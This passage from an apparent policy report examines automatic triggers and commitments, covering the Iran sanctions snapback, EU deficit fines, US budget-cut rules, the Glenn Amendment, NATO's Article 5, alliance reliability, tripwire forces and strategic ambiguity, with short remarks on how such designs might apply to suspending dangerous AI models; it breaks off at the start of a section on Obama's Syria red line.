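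Congress added a waiver to the coup law in December 2022, partly to make officials apply the law more consistently and openly. The coup finding on Niger the next year still took 76 days, and the State Department first used the waiver in 2024, to give Gabon maritime security assistance. A waiver makes it easier for officials to make an honest finding, but they may still prefer to say nothing if the law sets no deadline.

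## Making the response hard to block or cancel

Even after an official declares that a condition is met, opponents can vote down the response before it starts or repeal it afterwards. One defence is a *reverse vote*, in which the response takes effect unless a vote stops it. The most ambitious example is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran.

### How the snapback was meant to work

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit the programme in return for sanctions relief. This deal is called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action.

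The negotiators worried about what would happen if Iran broke the deal. In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains that under normal procedures any permanent member could have vetoed new sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* got round this by changing the question. The Council would vote on whether to continue the relief, and if it failed to agree, the old sanctions would return. The procedure has four steps:

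1. **Dispute stage.** A party that thinks another has broken the deal can take the matter to a joint commission of the parties, then to their foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board. This takes up to 35 days unless the parties extend it.
2. **Notification.** Any one of the states in the deal can notify the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
3. **Vote.** If no member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one. The Council must vote on it within 30 days of the notification.
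4. **Return of sanctions.** If the Council has not adopted that resolution, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can restore them by vetoing continued relief. Germany, which has no veto, could start the countdown, but the sanctions would return only if an ally vetoed continued relief or too few members voted for it.

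The country that gives notice doesn't have to prove a breach to anyone, and it can stop the countdown by telling the Council that the problem is solved. Restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts the deal had allowed. The arrangement would expire on 18 October 2025 if nobody had used it by then.

An inconsistency in the text caused trouble later. The resolution only "encourages" the parties to go through the dispute stage, but under the deal annexed to it, a notification is supposed to describe the "good-faith efforts" the country made to exhaust that stage.

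### The failed attempt of 2020

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. On 14 August 2020, its Security Council resolution to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran failed, with two votes in favour, two against and 11 abstentions. Six days later Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, delivered a letter to the Council's president to start the snapback of UN sanctions.

According to The Iran Primer, 13 of the 15 Security Council members wrote to the Council's president that the United States could not use the procedure because it had withdrawn from the deal. The United States replied that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, The National reports. This was a reasonable reading of the text, since nobody had amended the list of participants. But Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, had already told the Council in a letter of 21 August 2020 that the American letter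 did not count as a notification. On 25 August its ambassador said he was not in a position to take further action.

The United States waited out the 30 days anyway. On 19 September Pompeo announced that virtually all UN sanctions had returned, and the administration threatened to penalise countries that didn't enforce them, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wrote that there was "uncertainty" about whether the process had begun and that he would do nothing to implement the sanctions until it was resolved. It was still unresolved when the Biden administration withdrew the American letters on 18 February 2021 (JINSA's *2021 Letter to the UNSC Reversing Snapback*).

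The other members blocked a procedure that was supposed to be impossible to block. They did this without a vote, by refusing to recognise the notification that every later step depended on. A reverse vote removes one decision, but people still have to agree that the process has started.

### The return of sanctions in 2025

Iran began breaking the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States left it. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the dispute stage on 14 January 2020 and extended it indefinitely three weeks later, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. They did not use the snapback for more than five years, while Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent purity. The deal's limit was 3.67 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent.

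In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear programmes. The expiry date finally forced the three governments to decide, because they would lose the snapback in October if they did nothing. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) says they also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency that month, which is understandable because the American attempt had stalled under Indonesia's presidency.

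The Europeans notified the Council on 28 August. Their letter cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They offered to postpone the snapback if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In early September, Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement on inspections, but it set no dates, and the Europeans thought it was too little.

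On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained. A week later China and Russia proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, and the vote had the same result, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, or 8 p.m. in New York, so some accounts date their return to 27 September and others to the 28th.

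The resolution failed because it got only four votes, so no veto decided the outcome. Reversing the question mattered far more. If the Council had been voting on whether to impose sanctions, nine votes would have been just enough to pass them, but Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions.

### Two readings of the resolution

Russia's ambassador told the Council on 26 September that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Russia and China still hold that the sanctions are not in force. Both sides argued their cases at a Council meeting on 9 June 2026 (UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation*, 2026).

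Russia argued that the three European governments had forfeited the right to use the snapback by violating the deal themselves, and that they had skipped the dispute stage. It concluded that their letter did not count as a notification, that the vote of 19 September had no legal effect, and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 as planned. China added that the Council had never reached a consensus on whether the Europeans were entitled to act. Iran had used much the same arguments against the United States in 2020, when it said that even a participant would have to keep its own obligations, exhaust the dispute stage and act in good faith.

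France and the United Kingdom replied that they had followed the resolution's procedure. Iran had failed to meet its commitments, they had notified the Council, and the Council had declined to continue the sanctions relief. They argued that the six old resolutions then applied automatically and that the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry them out. The UN Secretariat, which had refused to act in 2020, agreed with them and restored the sanctions list.

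The European reading fits the text better. The three governments never left the deal, so the objection that defeated the American attempt doesn't apply to them. The binding paragraphs require only a notification from a participant and the absence of a new resolution. They don't mention consensus, which the procedure was designed to do without. The argument about expiry adds nothing, because the resolution doesn't expire if the old sanctions have returned. Russia's best argument is that the Europeans opened the dispute stage in 2020 but never completed it, and the annex does refer to exhausting it. But the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the dispute process, which is weak support for treating it as a legal precondition.

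No court is responsible for deciding whether the sanctions exist. Two permanent members of the Security Council can continue to deny it indefinitely and act on that view wherever the Council still needs their agreement.

### Law, enforcement and Iran's behaviour

The snapback worked as a legal mechanism, restoring six resolutions 30 days after the notification despite the objections of two permanent members. It also made the sanctions hard to remove, since lifting them requires a new resolution, which needs nine votes and which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto.

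Enforcement has gone much worse. The old resolutions provided for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to report violations. Guterres proposed members for the panel, but the Council has to approve them by consensus, so there was no panel for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In June 2026, two members blocked the committee's quarterly report. Liberia's representative proposed that the Secretariat report temporarily instead (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

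On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to renew the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal. The mandate was due to run out on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The committee survives because it has no fixed term. France said it would look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One model is the monitoring team that several governments set up outside the UN after Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024.

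The designers had reversed the veto for the sanctions but not for the people who would monitor them. The United States exploited a similar gap at the World Trade Organization. Since 1995 a ruling there has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States couldn't block rulings, so it blocked the appointment of appeal judges, which required consensus. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear appeals, but a country that loses a case can still file one.

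No one knows how well states are complying with the Iran sanctions, partly because no panel monitors compliance. Davenport expected little economic effect in any case, because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the trade the deal permitted. The UN measures matter more for arms, missiles and drones, including Iran's drone supplies to Russia.

The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even harder to judge. Iran's president said the country would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite earlier threats to leave, but Iran also said it would suspend the new inspection agreement (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since the strikes of June 2025. The stockpile included 440.9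 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran was at war with the United States and Israel again from early 2026, so the effects of the sanctions cannot be separated from those of the bombing. The threat of a snapback clearly failed to keep Iran within the deal's limits after 2019, though by then the United States had reimposed its own sanctions and Iran had much less to lose.

### The European Union's reverse vote

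The European Union uses a reverse vote to fine its own members, meaning that a fine takes effect unless enough finance ministers vote against it. Members have agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), and those that use the euro can be fined if they don't. Originally, a fine needed a qualified majority of finance ministers in favour. In November 2003, the ministers declined to take the next step towards fining France and Germany, which were both over the limit, and the rule lost much of its credibility.

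After the debt crisis, a 2011 law reversed the voting rule. When the European Commission, the Union's executive, recommends a fine, it takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Only euro countries other than the accused vote. In 2016 that left 18 voters, so stopping a fine would have taken at least ten countries with 65 percent of the voters' combined population. Under the old rule, a few large countries could have stopped a fine.

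The first real test came in 2016. Spain's 2015 deficit was 5.1 percent of GDP against a target of 4.2 percent, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent when it was supposed to be below 3 percent. On 12 July 2016 the ministers found that neither country had taken effective action. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 percent of GDP, or roughly €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

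But the law also let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine if the country gave good reasons. Both countries asked for this, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, which the ministers accepted in August. The reverse vote now made the cancellation hard to block, because a minister who wanted a fine above zero would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation.

There was a decent case for leniency. Spain and Portugal had both been through a severe recession, and Spain had about 20 percent unemployment and only a caretaker government. British voters had chosen to leave the EU a month earlier. A fine would also have increased the deficits it was meant to punish. Without one, Portugal's deficit fell to about 2 percent of GDP in 2016, and Spain's dropped below 3 percent in 2018.

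Still, finance ministers in other countries could see that the Commission would probably back down. When the Union rewrote its budget rules in 2024, no country had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The new rules lower the fine to at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until the country acts. The smaller fine may be easier to impose, because the Commission no longer has to choose between a very large sum and nothing.

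### American deficit targets

A national legislature can repeal any law it enacts, so it can be tempted to cancel an automatic response that it created. The United States has tried several times to commit itself to automatic budget cuts.

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set annual limits on the federal deficit that fell to zero in 1991. If forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion above the limit, the president had to order across-the-board cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Congress exempted some programmes, including Social Security pensions. The cuts were meant to be crude enough that both parties would prefer to negotiate.

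Congress didn't trust the president's budget office to make the forecast alone, so the law required estimates from both that office and the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress. The comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office, then settled the figures, and the president had to follow them. The first order cut $11.7 billion in March 1986.

In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down this procedure in *Bowsher v. Synar*, by seven votes to two. It held that an official whom Congress can remove from office, such as the comptroller general, may not exercise executive power by telling the president what to cut. The rest of the law survived, including a fallback that required Congress to vote for the cuts, so they were no longer automatic. Congress did vote to confirm the 1986 cuts. In 1987 it gave the comptroller general's role to the president's budget office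 and relaxed the limits.

| Fiscal year | Limit in the 1985 law ($ billion) | Limit in the 1987 law ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit exceeded the limit every year. But the trigger used a forecast made around the start of the year, so the government could avoid large cuts if an optimistic forecast showed a low enough deficit.

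By the summer of 1990, a recession and the cost of rescuing failed savings institutions had made optimistic forecasts impossible. The law would have required cuts of more than $80 billion, about a third of the money in the programmes it covered. Dismissing a third of military personnel was not politically feasible while troops were deploying to the Gulf. In November, Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the deficit limits with caps on spending and a rule that new laws must not add to the deficit.

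The threat pushed both sides into a serious budget agreement, and its defenders count that as a success. But because the response grew with the size of the miss, it had become too large to carry out.

### The cuts that took effect in 2013

Congress tried again in August 2011. A committee of both parties had until November to agree on how to reduce deficits by at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts of about $109 billion a year would begin in January 2013, again split between defence and other spending. The committee failed, and President Obama promised to veto any attempt to cancel the cuts without a replacement.

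Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's amount, but about $85 billion in cuts took effect on 1 March 2013. Hardly anyone in either party had wanted them. Neither party could get the votes to cancel them, because Republicans wouldn't accept higher taxes in their place and Democrats wouldn't accept deeper cuts to social programmes.

Congress's response depended a good deal on who was suffering. On 21 April the aviation authority began sending air traffic controllers home without pay, and flights were delayed across the country. Within a week both houses had passed a law letting the authority move money to keep the controllers at work. Congress passed no such law for Head Start, which provides preschool for poor families and had to drop about 57,000 children.

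In December 2013 Congress restored $63 billion over the next two years, and agreed to further increases in 2015, 2018 and 2019. From 2018 the spending limits were higher than they would have been without the automatic cuts. The one cut that has lasted takes 2 percent from what Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays hospitals and doctors. Congress suspended it during the pandemic but has since extended it into the 2030s, partly because the savings help pay for other laws.

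### The pay-as-you-go rule

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 looks stricter as written. The president's budget office keeps a running score of how much new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. If the score shows a cost at the end of the year, the president must order cuts to various benefit programmes, with cuts to Medicare limited to 4 percent. Social Security and many programmes for the poor are exempt.

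The rule produced no cuts in its first fifteen years. Congress excluded expensive laws from the score, moved the balance to a later year or erased it. The tax cuts of December 2017 would have triggered cuts of about $136 billion in 2018, according to the Congressional Budget Office, but Congress waived them within days in a law to keep the government open. Congress also more than once postponed the cuts due after the pandemic relief law of 2021.

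The tax and spending law of July 2025 was the largest case yet. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would reduce Medicare spending by about $45 billion in 2026 and $490 billion over the following eight years unless Congress intervened. Congress prevented the cuts in November 2025 through a clause in the law that ended a 43-day government shutdown.

Even opponents of a tax cut have little reason to insist on the penalty, because it falls on hospitals and patients instead of the people who received the tax cut. When the same vote reopens the government and waives the budget rule, legislators don't have to explain the waiver separately. The rule might have discouraged some smaller bills without leaving any evidence, but legislators who expect a waiver have no reason to worry about the penalty.

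### The Glenn Amendment

The Glenn Amendment, in its 1994 form, required the US president to impose sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device. The sanctions ended most aid, arms sales and government credit to the country, and barred American banks from lending to its government. The president could delay the sanctions briefly but could not waive them.

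India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 May and was sanctioned two days later. The trigger worked almost at once, partly because a nuclear explosion is hard to deny. US officials had spent years finding reasons to certify that Pakistan had no bomb, but they could no longer do so after Pakistan announced one.

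The sanctions also ended government guarantees for food exports. Pakistan was a major customer for American wheat, and growers in the north-west risked losing its business to other exporters. On 9 July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt food, and Clinton signed the exemption on 14 July, 62 days after the first sanctions. In October Congress let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and he began to do so later that year. In 1999 Congress removed the time limit. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions on 22 September 2001, when the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

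Neither India nor Pakistan gave up its weapons. The threat of sanctions had not deterred India, whose government had promised voters a nuclear arsenal, or Pakistan, which saw its rival test first and had already lost most American aid in 1990. The rule removed any doubt about whether the United States would react, but it also left Clinton with nothing to offer in return for restraint until Congress gave him the power to waive the sanctions.

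### Why some triggers held and others did not

| Trigger | Who bore the cost | Who could cancel it | How visible cancelling was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback, 2025 | Mainly Iran | The Security Council, subject to veto | A public vote on that question alone | Held in law, with weak enforcement |
| EU fines, 2016 | Spain and Portugal | The Commission, which proposed them | A public announcement | Set at zero |
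| Deficit limits, 1985 | Federal programmes | Congress and the president | New laws on the budget | Relaxed in 1987, replaced in 1990 |
| Automatic cuts, 2013 | Agencies, their staff and the public | Congress and the president, who disagreed | A prominent budget fight | Took effect, then eased within a year |
| Pay-as-you-go cuts | Medicare and other benefits | Congress and the president | A clause in a larger law | Never took effect |
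| Glenn Amendment, 1998 | India, Pakistan and American farmers | Congress and the president | A public vote with no opponents | Eased after two months |

The power to cancel the response seems to matter most. The snapback survived because its opponents needed nine votes and the consent of countries that wanted the sanctions. The 2013 cuts had no such protection, but disagreement between the two parties prevented their cancellation for a while. When everyone with a vote wanted to end the response, as with wheat exports, the automatic rule lasted only until they passed a new law.

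The next factor is the harm the response causes, and its size matters less than whether it falls on people the decision-makers answer to. The delayed flights cost far less than many of the other cuts in 2013, but they affected millions of voters, as well as members of Congress flying home. Visibility helps a trigger only if some group would object to cancelling it. The Senate, for example, had no need to hide its vote on food exports. Waiving the pay-as-you-go cuts in a separate bill would at least have given critics of the 2017 and 2025 laws a chance to object. Six cases are too few to establish how much each factor contributes, particularly since the Iran snapback differs from the American budget rules in nearly every respect.

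A national law that suspended any AI model above a capability threshold would have most of the weaknesses of the pay-as-you-go rule. The suspension would hurt a domestic company and every hospital, bank and ministry that used the model, and a legislature could exempt that model in one clause of a spending bill. Requiring a separate recorded vote would make this more awkward, but the legislature could repeal that requirement too. A treaty with a reverse vote would be harder to cancel, but the country where the company is based could refuse to recognise the finding, as Russia and China have done with Iran. It could also leave the inspectors short of staff unless the treaty had funded and appointed them beforehand, under the same reverse vote.

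A response that is harder to cancel does more harm when the trigger is false, so strong protection against cancellation best suits modest responses. If only a two-thirds vote could stop a three-week suspension of a model, the suspension would probably end before the model's customers could organise against it. A permanent ban with the same protection would give its opponents years to find the votes.

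## Deciding how exact an alliance promise should be

Few governments will agree to go to war automatically, so when they promise to defend an ally, they usually leave either the condition or the response partly undefined. This makes the promise easier to sign but also easier to escape, and nobody can be quite sure what it means until someone tests it.

### The Brussels Treaty and NATO's Article 5

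In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty. If one of them was attacked in Europe, Article IV required the others to give it "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power" (United Nations, 1948). A member that could have sent ten divisions but sent two would have broken the treaty.

The North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949 brought in the United States, Canada and five more European countries, but it required less of its members. Under Article 5, the allies consider an attack on one to be an attack on all, and each must help by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". According to American Heritage's *NATO's Nativity*, the Europeans wanted wording that clearly bound the United States to fight, but American senators were not ready to give up their power over war.

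Their objection was constitutional, because only Congress can declare war. Under an automatic duty to fight, an attack on Norway or Belgium would have put the United States at war without a vote of Congress. In June 1948 the Senate had voted 64 to 6 to support joining alliances, but only "by constitutional process". The Council on Foreign Relations calls that phrase critical because it assured senators of the final say. While the treaty was being drafted, Senate foreign relations committee chairman Tom Connally warned the administration of trouble if the text implied an automatic declaration of war, according to a memorandum in the Truman Library.

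Senator Forrest Donnell asked whether, if Russia invaded Norway, the United States could do its duty by sending 10 gallons of coal oil (CEPA's *Willfully Vague*). He thought it obviously could not, and concluded that the treaty would drag the country into European wars. The wording alone probably does allow such a token response, because a government that sent only oil could claim that it had done what it deemed necessary, though hardly anybody would believe it was acting in good faith. Article 5 obliges an ally to treat the attack as its own concern and to do something about it, but lets that ally decide how much to do.

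The treaty is more exact about where it applies. According to CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*, the Americans did not want to have to defend Europe's colonies, so Article 6 covers Europe, North America and the Atlantic islands north of the Tropic of Cancer. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 therefore did not trigger the promise.

### The invocation of 2001

NATO has invoked Article 5 once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The treaty's drafters had been thinking of Soviet armies, so the allies first had to decide whether an attack by a terrorist group counted. On 12 September they agreed that it would if it had come from abroad. American officials then presented their evidence, and on 2 October the allies confirmed that it had. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defence research institute, notes that the attack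 qualified because it came from abroad and hit a member, even though no state had carried it out.

The allies took one day to make a provisional declaration and three weeks to make a final one, but neither settled what anyone would do, and they negotiated the response separately. The United States asked for eight kinds of help, including intelligence, use of airspace and access to ports. NATO sent radar aircraft to patrol American skies from October 2001 to May 2002, and ships to the eastern Mediterranean. The United States began the war in Afghanistan on 7 October 2001 as its own operation, with partners it chose, and NATO did not take command of the international force in Kabul until August 2003.

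Stricter wording might not have changed much. The European Union has a clause, much like the Brussels Treaty's, that obliges members to help "by all the means in their power". France invoked it after the Paris attacks of November 2015, then had to arrange contributions country by country.

### How often allies keep their promises

Two studies in the 1980s found that states joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) argued that this figure understated how often allies kept their promises, because many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many do not require anyone to fight. They read each treaty and counted a promise as broken only if its conditions had been met. By that measure, allies kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time.

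A treaty's conditions can determine whether a country owes its ally help. Storm gives the example of the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, under which the United States had promised to act only against communist aggression. When India fought Pakistan in 1971, the United States therefore owed Pakistan nothing under that treaty, although the two countries had a separate agreement.

In 2018 Berkemeier and Fuhrmann applied much the same method to a longer period and found a much lower rate. Storm reports their results and counts 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards. The numbers of kept promises in this table follow from those counts and percentages.

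| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Several types of alliance | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several types of alliance | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts | 41% (42 of 102) |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | Defence pacts | 61% (36 of 59) |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% (6 of 43) |

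Most of the gap comes from the years after 1945. Allies may have become less reliable, but the treaties also became vaguer. Most American defence treaties with a single country only require each side to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Berkemeier and Fuhrmann read such a clause as a duty to fight, and count a state as fighting only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Storm thinks this reading overstates what the governments promised.

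By this measure the United States has kept no alliance promises since 1945, which is a good reason to doubt the measure. Storm finds only five cases in which it had a real obligation. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, when it was allied with both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting the other. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The US Navy escorted supply ships to the islands and Taiwan kept control of them, but the case counts as a broken promise because the Americans did not join the fighting.

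The sample also leaves out alliances that deterred every attack. Suppose 90 of 100 alliances are so believable that no opponent tests them. Opponents attack members of the other ten, and five of those alliances fail. Researchers would measure a reliability of 50 percent, even if all 90 untested alliances would have held. Storm calculates that war tested 53 percent of defence alliances before 1945 but only 19 percent afterwards, so this problem has probably got worse.

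The newest estimate lies between the two. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) find that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. They also find a lower rate after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but attribute it to a few closely related cases. These figures don't measure the probability that NATO would defend Estonia.

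Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states were more likely to break an alliance promise if their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed. An old guarantee therefore needs review even if its text hasn't changed.

### Tripwire forces

A government can try to make a vague promise more believable by stationing soldiers where an attack would kill them. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for these *tripwire forces* in 1966. The Western allies had about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, 7,000 of them American, and the Soviet army could have overrun them easily. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die". The treaty did not make a response automatic, but he argued that no American president could stay out after those deaths, because the country's pride and reputation would be at stake.

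Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt this for two reasons. First, a government can choose not to avenge its soldiers. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two United States destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. The United States also withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993. Second, an attacker may expect revenge and go ahead anyway, if it can seize the territory quickly and make the losses from retaking it too heavy.

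Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and Stalin refused. By September only 500 to 2,400 remained, and in April 1950 Stalin approved the plan on condition that the invasion be quick, so that the Americans would "not have time to come to their senses". The small force did not deter the attack, although the United States then fought, much as Schelling would have predicted.

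The case is suggestive, but between those two dates the Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb and the communists won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast accept that the American withdrawal was not enough by itself to cause the invasion.

They are more convincing about Berlin, the standard example of success. Soviet and East German archives show no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency, so there was apparently no attack for the garrison to deter. But the garrison's presence may be one reason there was no plan.

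Surveys have tested whether soldiers' deaths would make the public demand war. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) reports two experiments in which imagined attacks on American troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and more out of a wish for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. In a survey reported in Hot Air's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018), merely having troops in the attacked country raised support for intervention by only about 3 percentage points, whether there were a few thousand troops or tens of thousands, while a written treaty raised it by about 5 points.

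That comparison is somewhat at odds with the tripwire theory, which assumes that soldiers' deaths do much more than written promises to make a country fight. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes a similar experiment in six countries, where a formal alliance raised support for defending the victim. The increase was largest in Britain and second largest in the United States.

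Once a war is under way, deaths can even reduce support for fighting. *Losing on the Home Front?* combined survey answers from 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan and found that battlefield deaths increased demand for withdrawal. But answering a survey is different from watching coffins come home after a surprise attack, and a president may act before anyone polls the public. A tripwire force therefore seems to make intervention somewhat more likely, but not automatic.

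A larger force slows an attacker down, which helps regardless of anyone's feelings. In a 2016 war game that Reiter and Poast cite, Russian troops reached the edges of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours, long before NATO could send serious reinforcements. NATO has since moved towards larger forces in the Baltic states, and Germany is building up a brigade of about 5,000 people in Lithuania.

### Why a government might stay vague

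Governments may accept a vague promise in order to reach agreement, but some prefer one because an exact promise can make an ally reckless. An ally that is sure of rescue may provoke its neighbour or spend too little on its own defence, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. A vague promise also leaves an opponent unsure which acts are safe, so it may be more cautious about all of them. Benson argues in *Constructing International Security* that the best promise is sometimes tied to specific hostile acts and sometimes deliberately ambiguous.

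In an example with invented numbers, a hostile neighbour would gain 10 by attacking a small state if the state's powerful ally stayed out, and lose 30 if the ally joined in. The neighbour attacks only if it puts the chance of the ally joining below 25 percent. The small state is also tempted to seize a disputed island, which would start a war. It would gain 20 if its ally joined that war and lose 20 otherwise, so it seizes the island only if it puts the chance of the ally joining above 50 percent.

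Suppose a state is deciding whether to promise to defend a small ally against its neighbour. A firm promise deters the neighbour from attacking but encourages the ally to seize an island that both claim. A flat refusal restrains the ally but encourages the neighbour to attack. If both think there is about a 40 percent chance that the state will intervene, neither starts a war.

The powerful ally could get the same result with an exact promise to help only if the neighbour attacks first. Its help would then not depend on chance, but the promise works only if the ally can tell who started the war. In Benson's theory, the right choice therefore depends partly on how well the ally can observe the events leading up to the fighting.

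Ambiguity may achieve even more if the two sides disagree about the odds. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models a case in which each side plans for the answer it fears. Suppose the small state would seize the island if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that its ally would fight, while the neighbour would hold back only if it saw at least a 25 percent chance. No single figure can restrain both. But if all anyone knows is that the chance lies between 10 and 60 percent, a cautious neighbour plans for 60 and a cautious small state plans for 10, so both hold back. This depends on both sides being cautious. Leaders who start wars are often optimists, and with two optimists the neighbour would plan for 10 and the small state for 60, so neither would hold back.

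Governments that agreed to respond together to a dangerous AI project would face a similar choice. An exact promise would be better if inspectors could reliably see who had started a forbidden training run, though a vague threat might still worry a rival state if they could not. A vague rule would work poorly for a company, because it has to know what to test and which result obliges it to stop.

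### When vagueness misleads

The usual objection is that an opponent will guess wrong. If the neighbour in the example stood to gain 25 instead of 10, it would attack if it thought the chance of intervention was below about 45 percent. The vague promise that had deterred it would now fail, and the defender might not notice the change.

Historians have often blamed wars on vague promises. Perhaps the most famous example, according to Benson, is from July 1914, when the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, refused to promise Germany neutrality or to guarantee France and Russia his support. But Reiter and Poast show that German planners considered when British troops might arrive as well as whether they would come, and expected to win before those troops mattered. A clearer promise without troops in Belgium might not have stopped them.

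The other standard example, a speech by the American secretary of state Dean Acheson in January 1950, is weaker than it looks. Acheson described a defence line in the Pacific that seemed to leave out South Korea, and North Korea invaded five months later. But according to documents that Reiter and Poast cite, Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen".

Hiding information can also mislead the stronger side. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small country that refuses weapons inspections so that a big power can't tell whether it is armed. The doubt deters an attack much as a weapon would, so the country has less reason to build one. But the big power may attack an unarmed country by mistake. The 2003 invasion of Iraq may be an example, although the United States also had other motives.

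*Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* finds that less reliable alliances deter fewer disputes, but that the disputes they fail to deter are less likely to escalate. There may therefore be a trade-off between having fewer crises and having milder ones. The fear of being dragged into an ally's war may also be exaggerated. Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* finds that alliances have drawn the United States into far fewer avoidable conflicts than many observers assume. Either its allies were less reckless than people feared, or loopholes in its treaties allowed it to stay out of their conflicts.

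### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012 President Obama said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used in Syria's civil war would be a red line for the United States and would change his calculus. Both the trigger and the response were vague. He didn't specify how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch", and a changed calculus could mean anything from a speech to an invasion.

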